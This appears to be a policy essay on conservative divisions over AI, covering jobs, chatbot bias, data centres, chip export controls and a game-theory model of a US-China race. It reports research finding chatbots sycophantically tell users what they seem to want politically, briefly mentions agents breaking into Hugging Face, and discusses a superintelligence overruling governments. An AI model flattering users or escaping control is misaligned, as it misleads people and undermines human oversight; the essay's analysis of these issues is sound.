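The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee and was not among the enacted laws in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August. Like the GUARD Act, it will lapse in early January if Congress does not pass it by then. The same committee has given more attention to a rival bill from Jim Banks of Indiana and the Democrat John Hickenlooper, which Banks promoted in July at a hearing of the subcommittee he chairs. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), their bill would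 add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, was more worried that young people would lose the junior jobs in which they learn a career.

Hawley would go much further and reserve some work for humans. At NatCon he said only humans should drive cars and trucks, and in June 2026 he endorsed the Teamsters union's demand that Congress bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. He told American Compass he supports any technology that helps drivers but opposes replacing them. He would also allow only humans to dispense medication, provide personal counselling and argue in court.

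Hawley says there are 3.5 million truckers, although government figures for drivers of heavy trucks are closer to two million. Supporters of self-driving vehicles say they will improve safety and relieve a shortage of drivers. If they are right about safety, a ban would lead to more deaths. The philosopher Jon Elster raised a different problem in 1988, arguing that work gives people self-respect only if others value what it produces. If the law protects a driver from a cheaper and safer machine, he still delivers goods people need, but he may come to suspect that his wage is a kind of benefit payment.

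### An alliance with unions

Michael Toscano told NatCon that conservatives should learn from unions, and he also proposed an alliance with them. He said Trump would go down as one of America's greatest presidents if he brought the right and the unions together.

Unlike a statute, a union can negotiate over a particular machine in a particular warehouse, accept faster automation in exchange for retraining or higher pay, and revise the deal when the technology changes. It would also give workers some of the "rights over AI in their companies" that Hawley has called for but not defined.

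Parts of the alliance already exist. Hawley told the Teamsters' convention in Las Vegas in June 2026 that "AI cheerleaders" wanted to replace every job they could with an algorithm. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that his bill to speed up first contracts for new unions had passed the House the week before. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Right's growing crackup over organized labor*, he and Vance both oppose right-to-work laws, which let employees in unionised workplaces refuse to pay union fees. Republicans had defended those laws for generations.

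Other conservatives think the unions will never support them in return. Capital Research Center's *A Fatally Flawed Strategy*, which predates the quarrel over AI, argues that organised labour is so hostile to conservatives that it would not support any of their aims. The Teamsters are a partial exception. Their president, Sean O'Brien, spoke at the 2024 Republican convention and has grown closer to Trump, but he has also praised Kelly's bill for its focus on "the dignity of work". He appears to be seeking the best offer from either party.

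Unions disagree with Hawley about data centres. At the June convention of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, leaders demanded strict rules on AI but also saw work for their members in building its infrastructure, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley called for a national moratorium on data centres in November, after the Republicans' midterm defeat. A moratorium might please truck drivers who fear AI, but it would take jobs from union electricians.

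## Why do populists distrust the people who build AI?

Populists would object to the AI industry even if it created more jobs than it destroyed, because they do not trust the people who run it. Much of that distrust is older than ChatGPT. In January 2021, after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended him while he was president. Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Many conservatives concluded that a few executives could shut anyone out of public debate, and they do not want those executives, or others like them, to control a more powerful technology.

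### From banned accounts to AI

A commentary in The Daily Signal applied conservative complaints about tech censorship to AI in 2025, when House Republicans were trying to ban state AI laws. The writer recalled that Amazon had stopped selling a book on transgenderism by the conservative scholar Ryan T. Anderson, that Twitter had banned users for "misgendering", and that technology companies had worked with the Biden White House to censor debates over COVID-19. The writer asked why a Republican Congress would "give the tech companies more power". Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, said the ban would give Big Tech "the green light to censor conservatives", according to RedState (2025). NewsBusters' *AI Race Continues* warned that the ban could stop states from protecting free speech against AI companies, as Texas and Florida had done with laws against censorship by social networks.

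The evidence that social media companies treated conservatives unfairly is mixed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, and that he regretted not resisting more. But the Supreme Court threw out a case about such pressure that year because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the removals. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that Twitter users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in 2020 were over four times as likely to be suspended later as those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to unreliable news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged which sites were unreliable. Twitter could therefore have applied a neutral rule and still suspended more conservatives.

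Conservatives now have much more power over the platforms than they had in 2021. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored Trump's account, and Meta paid $25 million in January 2025 to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension. In *How the 'Censorship-Industrial Complex' Narrative Went From Fringe to Trump Policy*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed reporters who had documented lawsuits, investigations and visa restrictions against researchers whom the right accuses of helping to censor conservatives. A populist could reply that companies that change their rules to suit whoever is in office will do so again for a Democrat.

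This history has led populists to make four claims about AI companies: they build political bias into their models, hold too much wealth and power, buy influence in Washington, and make technology that will let them or the government watch everyone.

### Do chatbots lean left?

Most popular chatbots lean left, at least by default. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post analysis, Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind popular chatbots. He asked for answers of no more than 30 words and recorded whether each one gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Google's Gemini presented both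 sides more than 90 percent of the time. Musk's Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on Christian and conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the results. Anthropic objected that people do not normally use Claude this way and that it usually has more room for context. That is a fair point about a 30-word limit, but Gemini gave both sides within it.

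Other methods produce similar results. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with political parties' real votes, and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-conservative parties. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, asked five chatbots to rate 26 think tanks. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), centre-left think tanks averaged 3.4 out of 5 for objectivity and right-leaning ones averaged 1.8. These ratings are weaker evidence, because the institute was judging chatbots that rate organisations like itself, and some think tanks may really be more objective than others.

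Democrats often reply that Republicans "mistake fact-based outcomes for bias against conservatives", as Senator Markey of Massachusetts put it in a letter. Facts could explain a chatbot's answers about vaccines or the 2020 election result, but they don't settle whether America should abolish the electoral college.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) presents a more serious challenge. Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the same political questions several times, changing only what the asker said about themselves. On 500 survey questions that strongly divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77 percent of the time when the asker said nothing about themselves. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that fell to between 14 and 43 percent, putting all six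 models right of centre on these questions. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 percent.

The researchers then asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner's identity wasn't stated, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the likely questioner, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured bias is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

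The lean still affects the many people who ask about politics without mentioning their party. But their study contradicts Vance's prediction at Samford that developers would embed their worldview into "every search, every chat". A conservative who mentions his politics may get conservative answers, which should probably worry him too, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone is a poor source of information.

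### Who puts the bias there?

Vance's complaint is about developers' intentions, which a left-leaning answer does not prove. Scholars told Michigan Public (2025) that there was no proof that any company had deliberately designed a major chatbot to give liberal answers and censor conservative ones. Models learn from huge collections of text, and companies then pay people to score the models' responses and write instructions for how they should behave. Jon Stokes, a conservative who co-founded an AI company, blames this later stage in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He quotes an OpenAI paper acknowledging that the procedure aligned a model with the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Such a group could bias a model without anyone intending it.

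Companies have also made deliberate choices that went wrong. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people in its pictures, and in 2024 the model produced racially diverse images of America's Founders. Google apologised and paused the feature.

The clearest case of an owner shaping a chatbot's politics is that of Musk, whom Vance exempted. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, calls him "the one guy who's been caught doing it". In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated topics, and his company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Musk has also publicly promised to fix Grok after it gave answers he disliked. Researchers at Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that most had changed little as politics in Washington shifted, with Grok the notable exception. Musk's conduct undermines Vance's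 account of who is to blame, but it supports the populists' broader worry that one rich man can adjust what millions of people read.

Trump's remedy was an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company can meet the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the instructions it gives its model. If an agency cancels a contract because the model doesn't meet the rules, the company may have to pay the costs.

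The order covers only what the government buys and says that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", so it is much milder than its title suggests. Nearly a year later, the Post found that most models still leaned left by default. The order's main weakness is that its only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so an official could apply it strictly to one side.

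Conservatives have good reason to be wary of giving officials more power over what chatbots say. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes how Republican complaints moved from social networks to chatbots. Missouri's attorney general wrote to AI companies in July 2025 because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. An official who demands an explanation for an unflattering opinion is doing roughly what conservatives accused Biden's White House of doing in 2021.

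A better remedy may be to change the models' instructions. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-wing slant in popular models, but that a small change to the instructions made many of the models more neutral (Harrison 2025). Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party.

### Money, lobbying and surveillance

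Bannon told Stokes that the basic question was whether the "tech bros" or the American people would "run the deal". Rachel Bovard was talking about her own side when she told him, "I don't like Peter Thiel being at the head of my coalition." Thiel, an investor, was an early backer of both Trump and Vance. Populists like Bovard distrust rich technologists of any party, which makes their position more consistent than Vance's.

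The industry is enormously wealthy, but its power over customers is less secure. A federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, but declined in September 2025 to break the company up, partly because AI chatbots had become serious competitors. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to another chatbot in a minute, whereas Trump could not take his 88 million Twitter followers with him to Parler. Still, customers have fewer independent options than the number of chatbots suggests, because the leading developers either are giant companies or rely on them for computing power.

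The evidence that the industry bought influence is suggestive but not conclusive. UnHerd (2025) noted that many of Trump's technology donors backed the ban on state AI laws, and that lobbyists and the administration tried to add it to a defence bill after the Senate had rejected it. American Thinker's *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025) attacked a bill that would let companies seek waivers from federal rules, because the White House science adviser would have the final say. That adviser, Michael Kratsios, had worked for Thiel's investment firm and the AI company Scale AI. But donors also give to politicians who already agree with them, and Trump had his own reason to want fast development: he wanted to compete with China. The Senate removed the ban from his budget bill by 99 votes to 1, so if the industry was trying to buy influence, it had little success in Congress and more at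 the White House.

The wildest claims are about surveillance. DeWeese (2026), in *AI – a New Infrastructure or Threat to Human Society?*, describes data centres as part of a "digital control grid" that will record everyone's health, spending and movements, and links them to United Nations plans for global government. He offers no evidence that companies build them for this purpose, and ordinary demand for computing is enough to explain them. He also writes that 120,000 cameras from the company Flock record "everything you do, think, and say", but the cameras photograph cars and number plates.

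Still, the cameras give some reason to worry. In 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 of them, across many states, for one woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying large amounts of commercial data about Americans. With AI, it takes less work to search such records, and a good safeguard would have to bind the government as well as the companies. Populists who want the president to take charge of AI rarely say much about limits on the government.

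### Data centres and local consent

Few people meet an AI executive, but a data centre can be built near their home. *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (Volcovici and Baertlein, 2026) reports that local officials have sometimes signed non-disclosure agreements with developers and approved projects despite residents' objections. In *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, the conservative group Humans First also complains of shell companies and "backroom deals". A developer may have an ordinary reason for secrecy, such as keeping land prices down while it negotiates, but that does not justify keeping voters ignorant of what their council is about to approve.

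Some of the angriest opposition comes from strongly Republican areas. In Box Elder County, Utah, where nearly 80 percent of voters chose Trump in 2024, residents are fighting a 40,000-acre project backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that they object to its tax breaks and its likely effect on the Great Salt Lake, which is drying up. Kerwin Olson, who heads a consumer group in Indiana, told Fortune (2025) that he had never seen such anger in decades of work on energy. He described children sleeping in basements with headphones on because of the noise, and said their parents did not care about beating China.

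Complaints about water are often weaker than those about electricity. Stokes, who works in AI, cites estimates that data centres account for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, and calls the issue "essentially fake". A national average is a poor guide to conditions in a dry county, but even some local figures look small in context. Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026) mentions a proposed project in California's Imperial County that could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River. That is about 0.03 percent of what the valley's irrigation district, which mainly supplies farms, is entitled to take.

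Electricity is different because everyone on a grid shares some of its costs. Data centres used just over 4 percent of American electricity in 2024, and household bills had been rising for years before ChatGPT, as Stokes points out. But data centres had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing a year's generating capacity on the PJM grid, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, according to a 2025 calculation by PJM's independent monitor. Customers pay much of that through their bills, so Hawley's demand that data centres supply their own power addresses a real cost.

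Humans First organised the first nationwide protest on 18 July 2026. Its chair, Amy Kremer, was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative movement of 2009 against taxes and big government. She also helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol and led the May 2026 letter asking Trump to vet AI models, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. She sees the same gap between the elite and the base that produced the Tea Party and accuses politicians of "doing the bidding of big tech and big AI billionaires".

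Reuters counted 142 protests in 42 states, including 18 in Texas. The crowds were often small. About a dozen people came in Atlanta and another dozen in Tyler, Texas, while around 50 turned out in Imperial County in heat above 100 degrees Fahrenheit. CoStar News (2026) put the national total in the thousands. The Tea Party's first big day of protest, in April 2009, drew roughly 300,000 people by one careful estimate, so these protests have not yet matched the size of the movement Kremer compares them to.

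The protests also attracted people from outside the right. A left-leaning activist helped lead the one in Imperial County. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, protesters chanted "We want water, not AI!", and a New York Post writer remarked that they looked like "mostly lefties" (The New Republic, *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*).

Humans First calls itself "pro-innovation" on its website and says, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." Kremer and some other organisers told Reuters that they opposed moratoriums like the one in New York. Organisers asked for open decisions, protection of local resources, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises. Hawley went much further and called for a national moratorium in November. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, says its members work with residents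 to "strengthen, not strain" the places where they build.

The case for local consent fits the populists' defence of state AI laws, since both would keep decisions close to the people affected. But a county that blocks a data centre also restricts what a landowner may do with his land, which conservatives would normally see as a drawback. And if counties can decide, some will approve data centres.

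Local harm explains only part of the opposition to data centres. Just 8 percent of opponents live near one, according to *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026). Some of the others may fear higher electricity bills or expect a project nearby, but many seem to object to AI itself. Humans First encourages this by listing mass surveillance, job loss and "existential risk" alongside its complaints about local construction. Better noise limits would not satisfy people who oppose data centres for those reasons.

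### Would regulation help the giants?

The tech right agrees that big companies can be dangerous, but thinks populists have chosen the wrong remedy. Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors, and promised a level playing field for "Big Tech, 'little tech,' and all other developers", as The Daily Signal reported. That October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to force "woke AI" on the public through regulatory capture, according to 404 Media.

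There is decent evidence that regulation can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of the remaining business grew. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

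The argument is also hard to reconcile with the industry's own lobbying, because OpenAI and Google would have had little reason to ask the federal government to override state rules if those rules mainly protected the largest developers. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that a ban on state laws would benefit "a few near-monopolies", because they can make their case in Washington while citizens lose the help of their state representatives.

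Stokes prefers AI that individuals can run and alter themselves. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can then run the model without the developer's permission. No company can close the user's account, read the conversations or change the model's politics. This addresses the grievance of 2021 more directly than regulation could. Trump's AI Action Plan also encouraged such models.

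But owning a copy of a model does not remove its bias. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, came close behind OpenAI in the Post's test, and an owner would have to retrain or instruct the model to change its bias. Letting people run their own copies also conflicts with other conservative aims. If a teenager runs a companion chatbot on his own laptop, there may be no operator to check his age. A developer also cannot recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

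### "Woke globalists"

Populists also distrust people who warn about AI for a living. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a role in oversight for METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced models can do. Rasley, in *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, calls METR "just another group of globalists" who believe in open borders and "genderless pronouns", and objects to its ties to effective altruism. He would worry less about AI if a model's highest values were the Bible, the Ten Commandments and the Constitution. Stokes calls effective altruism "cultlike" and "anti-democratic", and says its followers are "catechizing the bots".

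These critics are right that the movement leans left. In its own surveys, roughly seven in ten respondents place themselves on the left or centre left, and very few on the right. This does not show that METR's tests are biased. METR measures, for example, how long a software task an AI system can complete, and a researcher's political views should not affect the result. Other researchers can also repeat such tests, which is a better way to check for bias than asking how the testers vote.

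Rasley's other objection is stronger. Citing the New York Post, he says that METR and Anthropic have overlapping connections that could create conflicts of interest. An inspector that shares friends and funders with the company it inspects may be too lenient, whatever its politics. METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which reduces the concern, but a government would still want testers with fewer ties to the industry.

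Kremer, Bannon and others asked Trump to vet models before release, but many of the people with the skills to do this have worked for the AI companies or belong to the safety community that Rasley distrusts. The government could train its own examiners, but it would have to start by hiring some of these people.

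## Does national sovereignty argue for faster AI or for limits?

Both sides of the right's dispute over AI say they want Americans to govern themselves. The tech right fears that China will build the strongest AI and dictate terms to everyone else. Populists and national conservatives share that fear, but they also worry about what the country would give up to win. Some of them think an advanced AI would itself be a kind of foreign power.

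### The case for getting there first

In September 2026, reporters asked Trump whether he shared AI researchers' fears of extinction. He said he had no such concerns, according to *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction* (Gil, 2026). He worried that America would be in "a very bad position" if it failed to win, and he put its lead over China at about a year.

The argument for racing usually starts from the premise that someone will build superintelligence. Fortune (2025) summarised the accelerationists' view as being that if superintelligence is inevitable, America had better get there before an authoritarian rival does. In an August 2026 op-ed, the America First Policy Institute asked readers to imagine that Beijing had developed the internet 30 years ago and that the world's information flowed through systems built by the Communist Party, and argued that losing the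 AI race would be worse.

This is a reasonable fear. Chinese law requires public chatbots to respect the party's line, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre. A country that relied on such models would import some of that censorship. The America First Policy Institute points out in its 2025 agenda that America already depends on Taiwan and other countries to make its AI chips. Electricity is another weakness. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, contrasts American energy capacity, stagnant since the 1970s, with China's rapidly growing grid.

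These are good reasons to want a lead, but they don't show that America must move as fast as it can. If Trump is right that the lead is a year, a 30-day government review of each new model would use up about a twelfth of it, and probably less, because the company could work on its next model during the review. The same review would use up a much larger share of the lead if it is only three to six months, as David Sacks estimated in June 2025.

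China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many of their chatbots before offering them to the public. Those rules mostly concern political speech, so they are not a model for America, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the country with more regulation must lose the AI race.

Supporters of the race sometimes use the argument against very small delays. When New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on new large data centres in July 2026, which left developers free to build in the other 49 states, the America First Policy Institute said the state wanted "to cede the AI race to China". The argument also seems to influence Trump strongly. On 21 May he dropped an order on voluntary controls for powerful models just before he was due to sign it, and an AFP report carried by NDTV said he dismisses regulation as a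 constraint on competing with China.

Laffin (2026) makes a gloomier conservative case for racing, one that does not depend on AI being safe, in *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*. Laffin argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans no longer have, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that any catastrophes are small. Americans do disagree about what AI is for, but people can agree on a safety rule without agreeing on a philosophy, as Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Judiciary Committee did with the GUARD Act.

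### Winning without becoming China

Populists dispute what it means to put America first. In May 2026, Amy Kremer's group Humans First organised a letter that defined it as "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people first", according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. On this view, the purpose of beating a rival is to protect Americans, so a government defeats that purpose if it lets companies endanger them in order to win.

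Even some supporters of the race accept part of this. The America First Policy Institute's agenda says that in beating China "we cannot become China", and mentions censorship, mass surveillance and authoritarian power. *Trump Wants America to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary on the Christian conservative news site The Washington Stand, asks how much liberty Americans might lose by winning. The writer, who has spent decades reading national security documents, thinks the most dangerous policy papers "move quickly past what matters most", and he counts the White House's March 2026 framework for AI legislation among them.

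Most of these worries are about how the government uses AI, and Congress could forbid mass surveillance without slowing any company down. Local self-government is harder to protect in a race with China. The same institute's agenda proposes replacing all federal permitting requirements for high-priority infrastructure with a "Gold Permit" and repealing state laws that delay such projects. These changes would help America build power plants and data centres as quickly as China does, but partly by weakening the rules that residents use to object.

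### Keeping chips and expertise from China

America can also try to stay ahead by slowing China down. Humans First proposed doing this through export controls and visa restrictions in its October 2026 platform, "America First AI Policy" (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

Export controls could work because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones. A Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. A government that controls what these few companies export can restrict what a rival can build.

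Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Steve Bannon "railed against the decision", according to an opinion piece in The Fulcrum, and Nikki Haley, Trump's former ambassador to the United Nations, said the harm to America would outweigh the financial gain. The following April, Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel that such sales were "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). By September, even the America First Policy Institute was warning that powerful chips were "moving into China again".

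Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have argued that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy from China's Huawei and help it become a stronger competitor. They could be right, in which case a ban on chip sales would hold China back for a few years but speed up its chip industry in the long run. The America First Policy Institute would try to prevent this with a global ban on selling China the key machines for making chips, which would require foreign governments to cooperate.

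Populists have the more consistent position. It is hard to argue both that China is too close behind for America to spend a month testing a model and that China should be allowed to buy the chips it needs to catch up.

Smugglers also get around export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, wants stronger enforcement and technology in advanced chips that verifies their location. The wide range of the smuggling estimate is a good argument for location verification, since a government can't enforce a limit on chips it can't find.

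### Who may work on American AI?

Visa restrictions are a much riskier way to hold China back, because American AI depends heavily on immigrants. *National Security AI Entrepreneur Visa* (Burke, 2024) cites a 2023 analysis finding that immigrants had founded or co-founded 65 percent of the companies on the Forbes AI 50 list. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked where AI researchers study and work, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States.

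Espionage is still a real danger. In 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese firms. But excluding talented people can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory before American officials accused him of being a communist. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

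In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose that laboratories vet their staff according to risk and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. This would be slower than a ban and would sometimes miss a spy, but it would make more sense for a country trying to stay ahead, especially if the vetting focused on people who can copy a model or its training methods.

The government tried something close to a ban in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest model. In response, Anthropic said it would disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers (Day, *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI*, 2026). Americans therefore lost access too, until the models came back on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

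### "Digital borders"

Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who challenged Palantir's Shyam Sankar at NatCon, said in his own talk there that conservatives who wanted stronger borders against migrants seemed "oblivious about protecting our digital borders". He argued that superintelligent systems would not be American "in any meaningful sense". They would not assimilate, marry or share the nation's faith, he said, but they would take its jobs, and a few could multiply into billions inside American data centres. Joe Allen made the same comparison more crudely when he spoke of "algorithmic immigrants". The America First Policy Institute makes a milder version, saying that the country protects workers from being undercut by illegal immigrant labour and should also protect them from replacement by "incompetent, unreliable AI".

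The comparison rests on a serious claim about sovereignty, that a nation governs itself only if nobody else can overrule its decisions. An AI with its own aims that was far better than the government at strategy, persuasion and hacking could overrule the government from a data centre in Texas as easily as from one in Beijing. It would have no allegiance to the country, even if all its makers were American citizens.

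Miller's argument depends on the AI having aims of its own. If it remains a tool, as Hawley described it in June 2026, the power belongs to whoever controls it, and populists already complain about those people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI systems can do serious harm without a foreign government behind them. But agents that go too far while carrying out a task are very different from a rival power with a lasting agenda.

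The comparison also assumes that newcomers with different customs threaten a nation. Most of Miller's audience probably agreed, but many Americans do not, and his warning about AI does not need this premise. Immigrants have human needs and affections, and their children usually grow up speaking English, whereas a machine might have nothing in common with its hosts. Someone who welcomes immigrants could still worry about superintelligence, but may stop listening when Miller compares the two.

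The comparison with immigration weakens Miller's case on jobs. The National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that immigration had very little effect on the overall wages of native-born Americans over ten years or more. One reason is that immigrants spend what they earn, which creates work for others. Miller's fear about jobs is more plausible where AI differs from immigration. An AI system does not rent a flat or buy groceries, and a company can copy it in minutes, whereas a new worker takes about 20 years to grow up.

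Border controls can't block AI systems that American companies build at home. A government that wanted to stop them would need the power to inspect or forbid what its own citizens make. That means domestic regulation, which many conservatives like much less than border control.

### Working through the race

The usual objection to Miller is that China will build superintelligence if America does not. He replied at NatCon that the two countries are "racing off a cliff". Once the major powers realised that building superintelligence was suicidal, he said, they would have "no temptation to defect" from a global ban.

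A simple game shows when he would be right. Suppose America and China each decide whether to stop or build. The table shows what each gets if nothing goes wrong, with America's number first.

| | China stops | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **America stops** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now suppose that if either country builds, there is a probability *p* of ruin, which leaves both with 0. This multiplies every expected payoff except the pair of 3s by 1 − *p*.

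If China stops, America gets 3 by stopping too and 4(1 − *p*) by building, so stopping is better when *p* is above 1/4. If China builds, America gets 1 − *p* by stopping and 2(1 − *p*) by building, so building is better for every *p* below 1. If America stops alone, it gives up the benefits and is still in danger, because China's AI can ruin both countries. China faces the same choices.

When *p* is below 1/4, each country does better by building, no matter what the other does. So both build and expect 2(1 − *p*) each, although they would have had 3 each if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to stop won't solve it because each country has a reason to break the promise.

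When *p*, the chance of ruin, is above 1/4, neither country wants to cheat on a ban that it expects the other to keep. But each will still build if it expects the other to build, so its choice depends on how much it trusts the other. If America thinks China will stop with probability *q*, America should stop only when *q* is greater than (1 − *p*)/(3*p*). With a 30 percent chance of ruin, America would have to be about 78 percent sure that China will stop. With a 50 percent chance, it would have to be only about 33 percent sure.

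Miller puts the chance of extinction well above 50 percent. If both governments agreed with him, neither would be tempted to break a ban, and even a fairly distrustful government should stop. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a figure of more than 10 percent, according to Gil. At exactly 10 percent, a lone builder expects a payoff of 3.6, more than the 3 it gets by keeping the ban. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would see an even larger gain from building alone. Miller's claim therefore depends on convincing Washington and Beijing that the danger is very high, and on each believing that the other is convinced.

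He could also defend it by appealing to his view that superintelligence would wreck work, marriage and religion even if humanity survived. That damage might make the payoff from building alone much less than 4. If it were less than 3, no government would want to cheat by building when its partner had stopped, however small the risk of ruin. But a government that expected its rival to build might still build too.

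The numbers are only illustrative. Marc Andreessen expects AI to bring abundance, so he would presumably value a world in which both countries build at more than 2. If it were worth 4, a ban would be worth having only when *p* was above 1/4. The game also leaves out every option between stopping and building, such as building more slowly with tests along the way. But it does explain why export controls appeal to populists. As long as the controls keep China from getting the chips it needs to build, America can slow down without having to trust China.

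### A treaty that nationalists could sign

Trust is easier if each side can check on the other. Suppose inspectors have probability *d* of catching a secret builder in time for the other country to build as well, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 2. The cheat's expected payoff is then (1 − *p*)(4 − 2*d*), where *p* is the chance of ruin. If *p* is 10 percent, this falls below 3 once *d* is above one-third, so even fairly unreliable inspections could make cheating a bad bet.

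Many conservatives dislike the idea of an international body that could tell Americans what they may build. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council in September 2025 that America totally rejected international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control over AI. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that Trump took the same position there a year later.

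But a treaty does not have to create a world regulator. Ronald Reagan, who liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", signed an agreement with the Soviet Union in 1987 to destroy a class of nuclear missiles. Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Utah, and Americans watched those of a Soviet missile factory. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, far more than the two-thirds the Constitution requires. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by secretly running an enormous weapons programme. Reagan's treaty lasted until 2019, when Trump withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

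AI would be harder to inspect than missiles because anyone with a model's weights can copy them onto a hard drive. Large data centres are easier to find because they need a lot of power and thousands of chips, and the location checks that CAIS recommends could help inspectors count the chips. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a limit based on chips would need regular revision. Americans would also have to accept Chinese inspectors at some of their most valuable facilities.

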